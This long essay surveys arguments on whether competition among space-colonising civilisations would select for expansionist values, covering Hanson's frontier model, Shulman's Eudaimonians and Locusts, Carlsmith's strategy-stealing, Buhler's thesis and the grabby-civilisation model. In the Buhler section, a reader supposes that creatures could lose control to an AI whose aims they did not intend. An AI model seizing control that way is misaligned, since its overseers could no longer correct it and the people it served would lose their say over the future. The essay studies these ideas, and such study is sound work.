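Hanson returned to the model ten years later in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, a book chapter about humanity's descendants a million years from now. He argues that the outcome depends on how well people coordinate during a crucial era. At one extreme, he imagines a stable central government that gives all colonists nearly the same personality for a million years. Every colonist also works to prevent deviations among neighbours and descendants. If the colonists all wanted to expand slowly, they would.

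The crucial era begins when competing groups first become able to travel between stars. While the economy around Earth is still growing or innovating quickly, those who remain there can punish a group that leaves without permission by sending richer and more advanced forces after it. Once technology stops improving, later forces have no such advantage, and the settlers' lead becomes harder to overcome. If enough settlers with varied personalities get far enough away, those around Earth can no longer control the frontier with threats or rewards.

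This argument is strongest for a frontier that moves at close to the speed of light. In the hop-and-stay example, even the faster settlers travel slowly enough that a laser pulse sent from Earth after 100,000 years would catch them in about 7,100 more. A singleton on Earth could still send them orders, but enforcing the orders would be much harder, because distant targets can dodge weapons.

The race also depends on nobody having property rights in empty oases. If the settlers had divided the stars in advance and everyone respected the division, nobody would gain by arriving early. Hanson thinks such claims would be especially hard to enforce against seeds travelling at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. The settlers could build the agreement into every seed, but a single lineage that ignored it could then take stars reserved for others. Armstrong and Sandberg's police probes would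 address this by reaching the stars first, but only a group already far ahead of its rivals could do that.

Partial coordination might not be enough to stop the race. In a March 1998 mailing-list exchange, Wei Dai asked whether large, well-coordinated regions would feel the pressure for speed only at their borders, leaving their interiors almost untouched. Hanson replied that he doubted the interiors would stay that way for long, but that someone would need to build a model to find out. In his 2008 chapter, he suggests that intense competition might produce cooperation within long, narrow "threads" of colonies. Members would avoid aiming at the same oases and would keep outsiders away, which would help their thread win the race but would not end it.

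Hanson estimates at least a 5% chance that his assumptions apply well to at least 5% of humanity's descendants, but he does not claim that this future is likely. He neither praises nor condemns the hard life at the frontier, and thinks colonists could still find value and happiness in it.

### How many generations the race needs

Hanson says his evolutionary approach requires colonists' personalities to vary enough, stay stable enough from parent to daughter colony, and compete over enough generations. Short hops easily provide enough generations, since crossing 100,000 light years, roughly the width of the Milky Way, takes 10,000 hops of 10 light years each.

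Armstrong and Sandberg reply that Hanson's result depends on these short hops, since direct launches could put as few as two steps between the original culture and any of its colonies. If each new colony has a one-in-10,000 chance of adopting a different strategy from its parent, the chance of at least one change is about 63% along a line of 10,000 colonies and 0.02% along a line of two.

Even if a colony changed, it would gain little, because its founders' probes would already be on the way to every other galaxy. In Hanson's model, by contrast, a faster variant always has unclaimed territory ahead, so its small advantage can build up over thousands of hops.

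Exact copying of the kind Finnveden and colleagues describe could weaken selection even over many short hops. The frontier would end up as fast as the fastest founder, but no faster. But copying would not help if one founding group already wanted to win at any cost. Hanson thinks one or two such groups, given enough generations, could make his predictions about the frontier accurate.

In a race run by direct launch, wealth would probably matter more than values. Sandberg considers two groups that start from the same place at the same time with the same technology. The richer group can send the same probes to the same targets slightly faster and win everywhere, unless the other group surprises it or both have reached some maximum speed. The richer group's values then spread, even if they have nothing to do with its wealth.

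However, competition could make some stops worthwhile again. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources sends a probe straight to a target 200 light years away at 0.83c, which takes about 240 years. Its poorer rival could reach only 0.55c and would take about 360 years. If the rival first settles nearby stars and uses their resources for a faster launch, it can arrive after 214 years. It wins only if it spends between 7 and 40 years gathering resources.

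Even so, Sandberg does not expect the race to use up a significant share of the universe. The resources in a region grow with the cube of its radius, so a group that wants a thousand times as much energy needs a region only ten times as wide. Extra energy also adds less and less speed as probes approach the speed of light. He makes an exception for rivals who have reached the speed limit and launch enormous numbers of probes, each with a small chance of success. He also warns that expansion can be dangerous even if it wastes little, because distant settlements may later fight or squander what they have, and nobody will be able to coordinate them.

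*Relativistic Colonization* suggests that probes could bring back both the generations and the waste without stopping. A probe might collect matter in flight, copy itself and carry a whole society that kept improving the design. Such probes could reach every part of a galaxy at nearly the same time, whereas an inert probe would have to land and then send out a second wave. But they would have to accelerate whatever they collected to their own speed by throwing other matter backwards, which would make that matter harder for later arrivals to use. Most of the universe's resources might then be used as rocket fuel.

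A reader objected that collecting matter in this way would take a huge amount of energy, and that going from 0.99c to 0.999c would bring very little benefit. The higher speed does require about 3.5 times as much energy per kilogram, but over a billion light years the probe would arrive about nine million years earlier, which is decisive if the first to arrive keeps everything. The reader's stronger objection is that, at these speeds, even a small detour to collect fuel could take more time than the extra speed saves. Whether selection would return therefore depends on whether a probe could refuel almost without slowing down, and nobody has designed one that can.

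### How fast and how long

In other models, the fastest or most aggressive strategy does not always win. In *Virulence as a Model for Interplanetary and Interstellar Colonisation*, Starling and Forgan (2013) simulated civilisations in an artificial Milky Way, each with random characteristics that determined its colonisation strategy. Some strategies resembled parasites, which exploit a host and spread quickly, while others resembled mutualists, which benefit the host. Without efficient travel between stars, mutualists did better, as slow-breeding species often do on remote islands. Parasitic strategies eventually won if interstellar colonisation was fast enough.

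Starling and Forgan thought the necessary speed would take so much energy that mutualism was probably the dominant strategy in the Galaxy. A civilisation that could collect most of its star's light might supply that energy much more easily. The simulation supports Hanson's claim that fast expansion can change which strategies succeed, but the reassuring conclusion about mutualism depends on fast travel remaining difficult.

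Olson's *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014) compares expansion strategies across the whole universe. In one comparison, a civilisation expands at 0.5c and takes 10 million years to make full use of the space it reaches, while another expands at 0.52c but takes 100 million years. The slower expander holds more of the universe at first and loses its lead only at late times. If we ignore the expansion of space, the faster one overtakes it after roughly 2.35 billion years. If the universe fills up before then, the slower strategy keeps its lead.

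### Who keeps the land behind the frontier

Most settled territory will eventually lie far behind the frontier, so what happens there matters more than life at the edge. The 1998 paper described these regions as nearly deserted, since colonists who still wanted to win the race would leave as soon as they could. But a lineage can remain competitive at the edge while occasionally leaving a few settlers behind. In his 2008 chapter, Hanson argues that this small diversion would be enough to populate the regions behind the frontier. Settlers who stayed at only a few oases could develop those and then spread to the empty ones nearby.

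Hanson also assumes that conquering even a moderately developed oasis would take far more resources than it was worth. The first settlers to stay could then keep their land, as in the world of permanent defence that MacAskill describes. Each lineage's share of a region would depend on how much of the frontier it held when the frontier passed through, and on how often it left settlers behind.

Suppose two equally fast lineages each hold half of the frontier. One leaves permanent settlers at one oasis in 100, and the other at one in 10,000. If both lineages' settlers spread equally well into empty territory, the lineage that leaves settlers more often would end up with about 99% of that territory. The race hardly affects how often a lineage leaves settlers, because leaving so few barely slows it down. Hanson therefore expects the values of those who stay to be somewhat arbitrary.

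Selection at the frontier could thus determine which lineages reach a region but not what they do with it. A lineage might race across a galaxy and leave behind people who want art and good company, provided that planning for this did not slow it down much. With no free land nearby, those people would face different pressures from their ancestors, and would do better if they used resources slowly and defended them well. Hanson expects local selection to favour some kinds of settlers eventually, but leaves open which ones.

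The later chapter also weakens the earlier explanation for the quiet sky. If colonists stayed at even a few oases, the region around Earth should have filled up soon after the wave passed, and astronomers should see signs of it. Hanson suggests that powerful weapons might have led the inhabitants to hide.

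## Eudaimonians and Locusts: what caring about other things costs

Hanson's frontier settlers could occasionally leave people behind to enjoy life without losing much ground. Carl Shulman, who also proposed the theory of emulation superorganisms, tried to estimate how much ground a civilisation would lose by caring about welfare at all. In a 2012 post on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium, he imagined two advanced civilisations that begin settling an otherwise empty universe from nearby starting points at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand their territory as fast as possible, and they produce little or negative welfare.

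If the Locusts were certain to take nearly everything, people who wanted a happy universe could do little about it. An even split without waste could be half as good as a universe belonging entirely to the Eudaimonians. Shulman expects a nearly even split, because the Eudaimonians can also expand at almost full speed until they reach the most distant galaxies in range, and only then start spending resources on happy lives.

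### A four-day handicap

A probe needs an AI to guide it and run its factories, along with star maps and a large library of technical knowledge. Shulman guesses that this might take many exabytes. Instructions to produce happy lives later might add one part in a billion, or a gigabyte per exabyte, which is roughly the text of a thousand long books. The instructions could be much shorter if the probe only had to obey orders travelling behind the frontier.

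Engines, shielding and machinery weigh far more than computer memory, so Shulman suggests that the instructions might slow a probe by only a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be 0.01 light years behind, or about four days at close to the speed of light.

Collisions, supernovae and the uneven spacing of stars would affect arrival times far more than that. So would the date of departure. Sandberg shows that waiting d years for a faster ship makes sense over a distance L if:

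d < L × (1/v₁ − 1/v₂)

Here v₁ is the speed of a ship that leaves now and v₂ is the speed of one that leaves later. Over a billion light years, it is worth waiting about a year for a speed improvement of one part in a billion. By the same formula, the Eudaimonians could make up for Shulman's trillionth by leaving four days before the Locusts.

The figure of one trillionth is a guess, and it fits written instructions better than a whole stored mind. At the density of DNA, a stored mind would add about 1.1 micrograms to Armstrong and Sandberg's 30-gram replicator. If the rest of the probe grew in proportion, the whole probe would be about one part in 27 million heavier. Launched with the same energy as a lighter rival travelling at 0.99c, it would arrive about six and a half years after the rival on a journey of 10 billion light years. The Eudaimonians could avoid this delay by using one part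 in 27 million more energy for each launch.

If the race never ended, even a tiny handicap would decide the outcome. Suppose the two civilisations start 10 light years apart and one is slower by a trillionth. The faster one must travel 10 trillion light years to gain 10 light years on its rival. In a boundless universe, it would eventually surround the slower one and take almost everything beyond, though the slower one might keep a sphere billions of light years across. But the reachable universe has a radius of only 16.5 billion light years, about 600 times less than the distance needed to gain those 10 light years.

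One reader objected that the plan demands a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is easier than finding a human with that much patience. Another reader doubted that anybody would build a probe for the sake of other people's happiness when one that only copied itself would be simpler. Shulman answered that launching the first probes would take an enormous collective effort, and that few people would support a machine that only spread.

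The second reader also feared that the Eudaimonians would have to use everything they won to defend it. Shulman thought they could at least use their resources quickly, before anyone took them. But computers can do far more with the same energy once the universe has cooled, and Sandberg cites an estimate that using resources too early could reduce what they achieve by a factor of 10^30. A civilisation that felt too threatened to wait might keep half the galaxies and still achieve only a tiny fraction of what it could have.

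### Expand first, spend later

Because of instrumental convergence, Shulman's reasoning applies to much more than happiness. Paul Christiano discussed the general idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The name comes from a mathematical argument that in certain games the second player cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could copy it.

In a July 2025 talk, *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains the assumption that agents with good values have no built-in disadvantage, since they can adopt whatever strategy works for their rivals. Under this assumption, a utilitarian who wants happiness and a machine that wants paperclips would settle, trade and fight in the same way, and would differ only in what they finally did with their resources.

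Carlsmith distinguishes the people or machines that do the work, the values that direct it, and the things those values are about. Parents who hire a guard for their children don't need the guard to love the children. Similarly, the workers in a settlement project could be as joyless as Bostrom's drudges while working towards a galaxy full of happy people. If the workers are conscious, though, their joyless lives count against the project.

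The agent in charge does have to be patient. Suppose it controls a sphere that expands at a constant speed, and it will spend everything it has at one moment of its choosing. Its holdings grow with the cube of time. If it discounts future benefits at a rate δ per year, it does best to choose the time t that maximises:

t³ × e^(−δt)

An agent that discounts the future at a rate of δ per year would stop expanding and spend its resources after 3/δ years. At a discount rate of 1% a year, it would stop after 300 years, while at a billionth a year it would wait 3 billion years. The stopping time doesn't depend on what the agent values. A utilitarian and a paperclip maker would stop at the same time if they were equally patient. Otherwise, the less patient one would end up with less territory.

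Selection would therefore act mainly on patience and planning skill, at least among agents that can plan this far ahead. Among short-sighted agents, it would act more on what they want, because an agent that enjoys growth for its own sake will expand without any foresight, while one that enjoys art needs foresight to postpone it. The degree to which competition changes values could thus depend on how many generations pass before most competitors are patient planners.

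### What extra speed is worth

The Eudaimonians' plan would be much less attractive if they had to burn most of their galaxies to keep up. Near the speed of light, each gain in speed costs far more than the last. The step from 0.99c to 0.999c, which takes about 3.5 times the kinetic energy, makes a probe only 0.9% faster. The figures below ignore the expansion of space:

| Speed | Kinetic energy, as a multiple of mc² | Arrival after light over a billion light years |
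|---|---|---|
| 0.9c | 1.3 | 111 million years |
| 0.99c | 6.1 | 10.1 million years |
| 0.999c | 21.4 | 1 million years |
| 0.9999c | 69.7 | 100,000 years |
| 0.99999c | 222.6 | 10,000 years |

Going from 0.9c to 0.99c saves about 101 million years. The last step in the table saves only 90,000 years but takes over thirty times as much additional energy.

Sandberg finds the same diminishing returns for a civilisation that turns a fraction f of its resources into probes and uses the rest to launch them. If it can convert matter into energy perfectly, the speed of the probes is:

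v = c × √(1 − f²)

Probes that make up half of the resources can travel at 0.866c, and probes that make up a tenth can travel at 0.995c. If the civilisation cuts the share from a tenth to a hundredth, it has a tenth as many probes, and they travel only half a per cent faster.

Dust and radiation may also set a maximum speed. Sandberg considers a very high limit, at which a probe's energy is 100 million times its energy at rest and the radiation left over from the Big Bang becomes a hazard. To reach it, a civilisation would need to harvest a region only 464 times as wide as the one it needs for 0.87c. The Eudaimonians could therefore race at nearly the maximum speed and still have most of the universe left to enjoy.

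But diminishing returns are much less reassuring if the first to arrive keeps a galaxy forever. A civilisation that arrives a day before its rivals then gains as much as one that arrives a million years before them, so it may be willing to give up almost anything for the last tiny increase in speed.

A simple contest shows how much two rivals might waste. Each holds half of one galaxy and can burn any part of it to win a share of a second galaxy. Their shares are proportional to what they burn. If player A burns a and player B burns b, A ends up with:

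(0.5 − a) + a / (a + b)

If both players want to keep as much as possible, each does best to burn 0.25, half of what it started with. They then split the second galaxy and finish with 0.75 each. If they had agreed to split it without a contest, they would have finished with 1 each.

Now suppose B is a Locust, which doesn't care about keeping the first galaxy and burns its entire half. A's best response is to burn about 0.21, which wins it only 29% of the second galaxy. If A copied the Locust, it would win half of the second galaxy but keep none of the first, and would be worse off overall. But with two or more new galaxies at stake, A does best to burn everything too, and the players share the new galaxies equally.

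This fits Shulman's account of how such a race would develop. Settlers behind the frontier might dismantle whole solar systems to build rockets with a one in 10 trillion chance of catching up, or use clusters of galaxies to build telescopes and send the leaders advice that made them a trillionth faster. The Eudaimonians would join in if this gained them enough territory. But as the universe filled up, they would stop well before the Locusts, because they would have no reason to burn the last galaxies they reached. The Locusts' willingness to burn everything would therefore help them mainly when little territory was left to win.

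The contest depends on the assumption that burning more resources always wins more, which people still disputed in 2026. Sceptics argued that a civilisation could send a vast number of probes at almost top speed using a tiny share of its resources, and that by the time settlers had harvested the galaxies in the middle, the frontier would be too far away for the extra energy to help. Others replied that a civilisation could spend the energy on more ships, or on warships, rather than on speed. If probes could cross only about ten times the usual distance between galaxies, and settlers could turn stars into energy quickly, even galaxies in the middle would have targets worth burning resources for.

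Hanson's papers don't settle this, because they never estimate what fraction of the universe's resources a race would use up. The fraction could be very small. A race across the Milky Way at close to the speed of light would take about 100,000 years, while a star like the Sun shines for about 10 billion. Settlers who used all the starlight during the race would consume about one part in 100,000 of such stars' lifetime output. They would use up much more if they could take a star apart and use its mass.

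### When copying a rival fails

Carlsmith distinguishes waste from a disadvantage in competition, because they have different remedies. Two civilisations that would both rather keep their galaxies have a reason to agree to race more slowly. Even a paperclip maker would rather turn a galaxy into paperclips than burn it for a 1% gain in speed. A Locust would refuse such an agreement because it wants to burn galaxies. It would also enjoy an arms race, so it might force its neighbours to put a lot of their resources into defence.

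Carlsmith lists other reasons why good agents may be unable to copy a successful rival:

- They may refuse to lie, cheat or steal.
- The winning strategy may involve suffering or tyranny, which they would regard as a loss in itself.
- They may have to protect vulnerable biological humans.
- Their rivals may save time and money by not reflecting, or by not worrying about value drift.
- Their rivals' values may be easier to spread by persuasion.

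A willingness to risk disaster can also be an advantage. Imagine a race that only one side can win. Side A values its own victory at 3, its rival's at 2 and the ruin of both at 0. Side B values its own victory at 3 and everything else at 0. A moves first and can surrender, wait or take a gamble with a 60% chance of victory and a 40% chance of ruining both sides. If A waits, B gets the same choices. If both wait, each has an even chance of winning.

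B would gamble, because that is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to it, compared with 1.5 for waiting. For A, waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, gambling is worth 1.8 and surrendering is worth 2. A surrenders immediately, and B wins without gambling. Both sides had the same moves, but A lost because it cared about what would happen if it didn't win.

These examples show that strategy-stealing can fail, but they don't show how often it will. Carlsmith admits that the Locusts are a slightly unfair test, since one can nearly always invent a rival with some advantage. Real competition might never produce anything like them, and many agents with bad values would have their own scruples or weaknesses. He also notes that Locusts would need to be intelligent enough to build spaceships. If consciousness comes with that kind of intelligence, a universe full of them might still have some value.

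Carlsmith nevertheless thinks that the best futures would require someone to prevent Locusts from arising or becoming powerful. He shares the common worry that an authority able to do this could become a tyranny. One reader of his transcript thinks such control matters less than he suggests. The reader puts the chance that defence has the advantage in space at perhaps 80%, and so estimates that completely unrestrained Locusts would reduce the future's expected value by about 20%. The reader makes an exception for anyone who could trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would destroy everything it reached.

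### Buhler's thesis and concern for suffering

In *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* (2023), Jim Buhler asks how much this should change our expectations about the values of powerful civilisations. He argues that some values encourage expansion more than others, so, other things being equal, they should be more common among the civilisations that expand the most. He considers this trivially true. The main uncertainty is how strong the effect is.

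Buhler expects selection within a civilisation to matter much more than selection between civilisations, because it has more room to operate. An early lock-in of values would leave only selection between civilisations. He thinks internal selection might be stronger than people assume, because advanced AI could speed it up and because people's unusual freedom today to believe and value almost anything may not last in a civilisation devoted to expansion. But he also takes seriously the expand-first argument, which he calls the convergent preemptive colonization argument. He accepts that it may leave little for selection to act on, though he thinks Shulman's version is open to challenge.

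Buhler's most troubling conclusion is that the most powerful civilisations probably won't care much about suffering. The expand-first argument is a weaker reply to this conclusion, because the Eudaimonians can postpone happiness until they have finished expanding, but a civilisation that refuses to cause suffering must do so from the start. A reader gives the example of a technology that requires software components that suffer. A civilisation that refused to build them could fall behind both those that did not care and those that accepted some suffering now to gain control of more resources.

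This would matter only if there were no good alternative. The reader compares technological progress to climbing a mountain. A climber who rejects one path may find another, or may discover that every route passes through the same narrow gap. Nobody knows which possibility better describes advanced technology.

Acting on a scruple could delay a probe far more than carrying instructions for later would. Suppose that using control software incapable of suffering makes a probe 10% heavier. With the same launch energy, it would leave at about 0.988c instead of 0.99c and arrive some 18 million years later over a distance of 10 billion light years, whereas Shulman's instructions would delay it by four days. The civilisation could keep its probes at full speed by sending about 9% fewer of them.

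A civilisation that wanted to minimise total suffering might use the faster probes. Shulman points out that a probe is mostly fuel, engines and shielding, with little room for computing, so any suffering on board would probably be small compared with what could happen in the galaxies it claimed. An absolute rule against creating suffering would forbid this trade and so slow expansion, but a civilisation can care a great deal about suffering without holding that rule.

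Several readers thought Buhler's selection effect would be weak. One said that the people trying to control advanced AI seem only somewhat more eager for power than average, and that strong selection would need many different agents to compete for a long time. Buhler replied that the relevant competition, a race to settle space, has not begun. He imagined a world where AI served both people who wanted to expand whatever the consequences and people who wanted to do so safely. The first group might win a direct race, or gradually push the cautious members out of any joint project.

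Another reader suggested that efficient engines, perhaps using small black holes, could let even a slightly expansionist civilisation travel at almost the speed of light, so a more eager rival could go hardly any faster. This is a good reply when the rivals' probes differ only in speed, but it does not apply to a civilisation that refuses to use such engines.

A third reader thought that AI might undo much of the earlier selection. Evolution and culture may favour certain values in living creatures, but if those creatures lose control to an AI whose aims they did not intend, its values could be close to random. Selection between such AIs would have to start almost from the beginning.

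### Whether values and competition can separate

The expand-first argument assumes that the agent and its successors will still want the same things when it is time to use the resources they have gathered. Some people give money to charity while they are young because they fear they will become less generous, and some believers avoid books that might weaken their faith. Both give something up to protect their present values. An agent that would be content with any powerful successor doesn't have to make such sacrifices, which may give it an advantage over every agent that wants something more specific.

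Suppose two groups must each redesign their minds 100 times before they can build the best possible probes. The careful group takes 13 months over each redesign, including one month to check that its successors share its aims. The reckless group skips the check and finishes in 100 years, more than eight years before the careful group. But if each unchecked redesign has a 1% chance of changing its aims, the reckless group has only about a 37% chance of keeping them. Competition would then favor groups that don't care what their successors want, so the winner could end up with almost any aims.

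How serious this is depends on when the redesigning stops. If both groups finish it before they launch anything, the careful group falls eight years behind only once, because it can then copy itself exactly. If every colony has to keep inventing new kinds of mind, the delays add up. Recklessness is more tempting while there is empty territory, because a group with an untested design can multiply into it. Once settlers have claimed everything, each group can on average do no more than replace itself, so it has less to gain by gambling.

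The societies that control their members' beliefs most strictly are not the most powerful ones today, which is some evidence that protecting values makes a society less competitive. However, none of them could restore and consult its founders, as an AI-run institution might, so the comparison probably overstates the disadvantage for machines.

If competition continues to shape values, it will be bad for people who want to preserve particular human values. It will also be bad for a paperclip maker, which has to check its successors just as carefully. Continued competition could therefore make a single fanatical aim less likely to take over the universe. The successors might be more like an alien species, with a changing mixture of aims, some of which humans might respect.

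Values may also be impossible to send as a separate set of instructions. In his keynote *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), Beren Millidge rejects the view that human values are an arbitrary set of bits for somebody to specify. If caring about friends is largely a way of living among them, a probe could carry a perfect description of friendship without the machines around it caring about anyone. Sending stored minds instead of descriptions would avoid some of this problem, but it would add the six and a half years calculated above or take a little extra energy.

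### Which values are exposed

Of the four kinds of value distinguished at the start, those that oppose survival are still the most vulnerable to selection, but only if their holders act on them at once. A civilisation that wants its own line to end will stop competing, but one that wants all life to end has a reason to reach every galaxy first, so it could be as expansionist as the Locusts.

Some agents want to survive only as a means to something else, such as creating great art. Competition threatens their values much less than it first appears to. If they are patient, they can expand almost as fast as anyone, provided they can defend what they gain and trust their successors to use it as planned. Without that trust, they have to either settle for less of what they value now or risk never getting any.

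Agents that want expansion for its own sake need less patience and never have to stop to enjoy their gains. This helps them most against short-sighted rivals. They have a clear advantage over patient rivals only where winning more territory means using up resources that those rivals would rather keep.

The more a value that limits the means of survival handicaps an agent during the race, the more vulnerable that value is to competition. Refusing to settle inhabited planets would barely handicap an agent in a nearly empty universe, but refusing to use the fastest engine could lose it most of the reachable galaxies. Promising to observe the limit later doesn't help, because by then the agent will already have done what the value forbids.

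## When expanding civilisations meet: selection among singletons

A singleton could end competition on its home world and in every galaxy its probes settled, but it couldn't stop another civilisation from doing the same a billion light years away. If both kept expanding, their frontiers would eventually meet. Neither would then count as a singleton, because each would have a rival within reach. Such meetings could bring back the selection that each had ended at home, depending on how common expanding civilisations are, how often they compete and what they do when they meet.

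### The grabby-civilisation model

One set of estimates comes from Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. They call a civilisation grabby if it expands steadily, visibly changes the space it holds, prevents new civilisations from arising there and lasts unless another grabby civilisation displaces it. Their model has three parameters:

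1. the speed of expansion, which is the same for every grabby civilisation;
2. a power, n, which sets how steeply the chance that one has appeared rises with time;
3. a timescale, which sets how common they are overall.

The power comes from the "hard steps" model that the physicist Brandon Carter introduced in 1983. Suppose life has to pass through n unlikely steps to reach a certain stage, and each step would usually take far longer than its planet stays habitable. The chance of completing them all within time T is then proportional to Tⁿ. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance. Cancer researchers use the same formula, because a cell typically needs six or seven unlikely mutations to become cancerous.

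Earth's history gives a rough estimate of n. If life passes e hard steps while a planet is habitable, the gaps before, between and after those steps should each average the habitable period divided by e + 1. Earth's habitable period is about 5.4 billion years. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years into it, which suggests about 12 steps, and about 1.1 billion years remain, which suggests about four. Hanson and colleagues use n = 6 as their middle estimate and consider anything from 3 to 12 plausible.

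With a power that high, humanity seems to have arrived very early. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, some of them about two thousand times longer. If planets around those stars can support advanced life, nearly all civilisations should appear in the distant future. Even if no planet stayed habitable for more than 10 billion years, humanity would still be in roughly the first tenth of arrivals, assuming six hard steps. Hanson and colleagues explain this by proposing that grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, so a civilisation like humanity has to appear before then or not at all.

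Hanson and colleagues set the timescale by assuming that the present, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, is a typical date for a grabby civilisation to begin. They infer the expansion speed from the fact that astronomers see no such civilisations. By such dates, grabby civilisations should hold a third to a half of the universe, and most of the regions within view would look far larger than the full moon. Their absence from the sky would be surprising if they expanded slowly, but not if they moved almost as fast as light. They would then arrive soon after they became visible, so anyone able to see them would probably already be inside their territory. Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby civilisations expand at more than half the speed of light.

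With these values, each grabby civilisation would eventually hold between about 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If humanity's descendants also expanded, they would meet another civilisation in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Ord's 20 billion reachable galaxies would have room for roughly 700 to 200,000 such civilisations.

### Whether an early arrival is evidence

These numbers depend on the hard steps. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) challenges the model's main assumptions using the shared history of life and the Earth's surface. It proposes a testable alternative in which the evolution of humans or something like them was more predictable, but does not claim to disprove Carter's model. Fewer hard steps would make it less surprising that humanity appeared when it did, particularly if planets around small, long-lived stars are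 also poor places for life.

*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) uses a model without hard steps. The model gives every galaxy the same constant chance of producing something that spreads, such as self-copying probes. Its only other inputs are the speed of spread and the date when spreading could first begin. If spreading could begin 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and moved at a tenth of the speed of light, about one start per million galaxies would have been enough to fill half the universe by now. Near the speed of light, one per billion galaxies would be enough.

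Under Kipping's formula, civilisations would have filled 99.9% of the universe if the rate were ten times higher, and only about 7% if it were ten times lower. Contact between civilisations therefore depends heavily on this rate, which nobody knows. If one civilisation starts per 20 billion galaxies, for example, a singleton from Earth might never meet another civilisation.

Even if the hard steps are real, Friederich and Wenmackers (2023), in *The future of intelligence in the Universe*, deny that humanity's early date supports the grabby scenario. They compare the inference to the Doomsday argument, which concludes from the number of people born so far that humanity will probably die out fairly soon. Suppose that only 1,000 civilisations will ever arise if grabby ones take over, and a million if they don't. If humanity is equally likely to hold any position in the order, it is certain to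 be among the first 1,000 in the grabby scenario and has a 1-in-1,000 chance otherwise. Learning that it is among the first 1,000 would therefore multiply the odds of the grabby scenario by 1,000. Even odds would become 1,000 to 1, but odds of one to a million would become only one to a thousand.

The starting odds therefore matter a great deal but are hard to set. They would have to come from someone who knew physics and the life histories of stars but not when humans live, and no real person has ever been in that position. Friederich and Wenmackers also show that the same style of reasoning can support the opposite conclusion. If grabby civilisations fill the universe, most intelligent beings will belong to one and live much later than humans do. If we reason as though we could have been any of those beings, we should be surprised to live so early and outside a grabby civilisation, which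 counts against the scenario.

The reversal shows that the result depends on whom humans count as their peers, not that grabby civilisations are unlikely. To argue that they are, Friederich and Wenmackers point out that the scenario combines five assumptions: the civilisations follow the power law, expand fast, last, change their surroundings visibly and suppress newcomers. If each assumption had an independent 50% chance of being right, the whole scenario would have about a 3% chance. However, the assumptions may not be independent. And if only one civilisation in a thousand overcame the obstacles to expansion, those few could still occupy most of the territory, so an objection to fast expansion has to apply to nearly every civilisation.

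### Quiet expansion and coexistence

Friederich and Wenmackers accept that speed and durability would help a civilisation become widespread, but they doubt that it would also have to be conspicuous. Collecting most of a star's energy takes time, and probes might get enough fuel from planets or their atmospheres. A civilisation could also expand out of curiosity, or to detect threats early, without wanting to rebuild everything it reached.

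They add that a civilisation hoping to expand forever has to plan for space that others already occupy. It could try to eliminate them or find a way to share. Sharing can leave both sides better off, so they suspect that the most widespread civilisations will aim for coexistence, at least with willing neighbours. Such civilisations would have reasons to leave little trace. Big changes to a region could make it useless to others, advertise its resources, suggest an intention to monopolise it or help an attacker prepare.

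Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, also predicts quiet expansion, because he thinks AI systems would manage it. He expects them to send out small probes for safety, science and the preservation of knowledge, and to strictly control copying because runaway copies would be dangerous. On his estimates, a 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light needs only about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of energy, and probes at that speed could cross the Galaxy in about 10 million years. But even quiet probes should have reached the solar system if anyone nearby had launched them long ago. Ivliev therefore concludes that no old civilisation capable of launching such probes arose within reach of Earth.

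Both arguments give us less reason to expect a universe divided into blocks with visible borders. But sharing territory might give selection more opportunity. Civilisations that met only at a border might have little effect on one another's interiors, whereas those sharing the same galaxies could compete for stars and energy for billions of years, and small differences in growth could build up. An agreement not to fight would not prevent this unless it also fixed each side's share.

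### One round or ten

Suppose that 1% of civilisations are pure expanders, which care about nothing except expansion, and that each takes three times as much space as an ordinary civilisation. Once they have filled the universe, pure expanders hold 3 / (3 + 99), or about 2.9% of it. This is a single round of filtering. If their territories then competed again with the same threefold advantage, and kept doing so, the result would be very different:

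| Rounds | Share held by pure expanders |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 2.9% |
| 2 | 8.3% |
| 4 | 45% |
| 5 | 71% |
| 10 | 99.8% |

One round can still be decisive against civilisations that don't expand. If 99 civilisations each stay in their home galaxy and one takes a million galaxies, the expander holds 99.99% of the total. The effect is much weaker among civilisations that expand. If Hanson and colleagues are right that expanding civilisations all travel at more than half the speed of light, none can be more than twice as fast as another. With equal time and only empty space to expand into, the fastest could take at most eight times the volume of the slowest. That would raise the pure expanders' share from 1% to about 7.5%.

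Luck could easily matter more than values. In the grabby-civilisation model, all civilisations expand at the same speed, and those that start earliest tend to end up with the most space. Volume grows with the cube of time, so a civilisation that expands for 44% longer before its neighbours stop it gets the same threefold advantage as the pure expanders. Its early start may have more to do with its planet's history than with its values.

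Further rounds would require more competition after the first meeting, such as a series of conquests in which winners absorb losers and then fight the next neighbour. Time is a serious obstacle to this. By Hanson and colleagues' count of galaxies, a territory of a million galaxies is now about a billion light years across, so even a conqueror moving at the speed of light would need about a billion years to cross it. If its territory doubled with each conquest, ten rounds would take about 35 billion years, without allowing for the expansion of space. By then, most of its distant targets would have moved out of reach. Ten rounds therefore look unlikely even if attackers usually won, which Millidge's analysis suggests they would not.

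Civilisations that meet once and keep their territory resemble the first round much more than the tenth. They also may not reproduce. A civilisation could split into independent descendants, but they would start out surrounded by neighbours, unlike a young colony with empty space to expand into.

If settlers advance in short hops, as Hanson and colleagues assume, each civilisation could go through many more rounds of internal selection before it meets another. A singleton that instead sends exact copies of itself directly to their destinations might reach the border with its founders' values intact.

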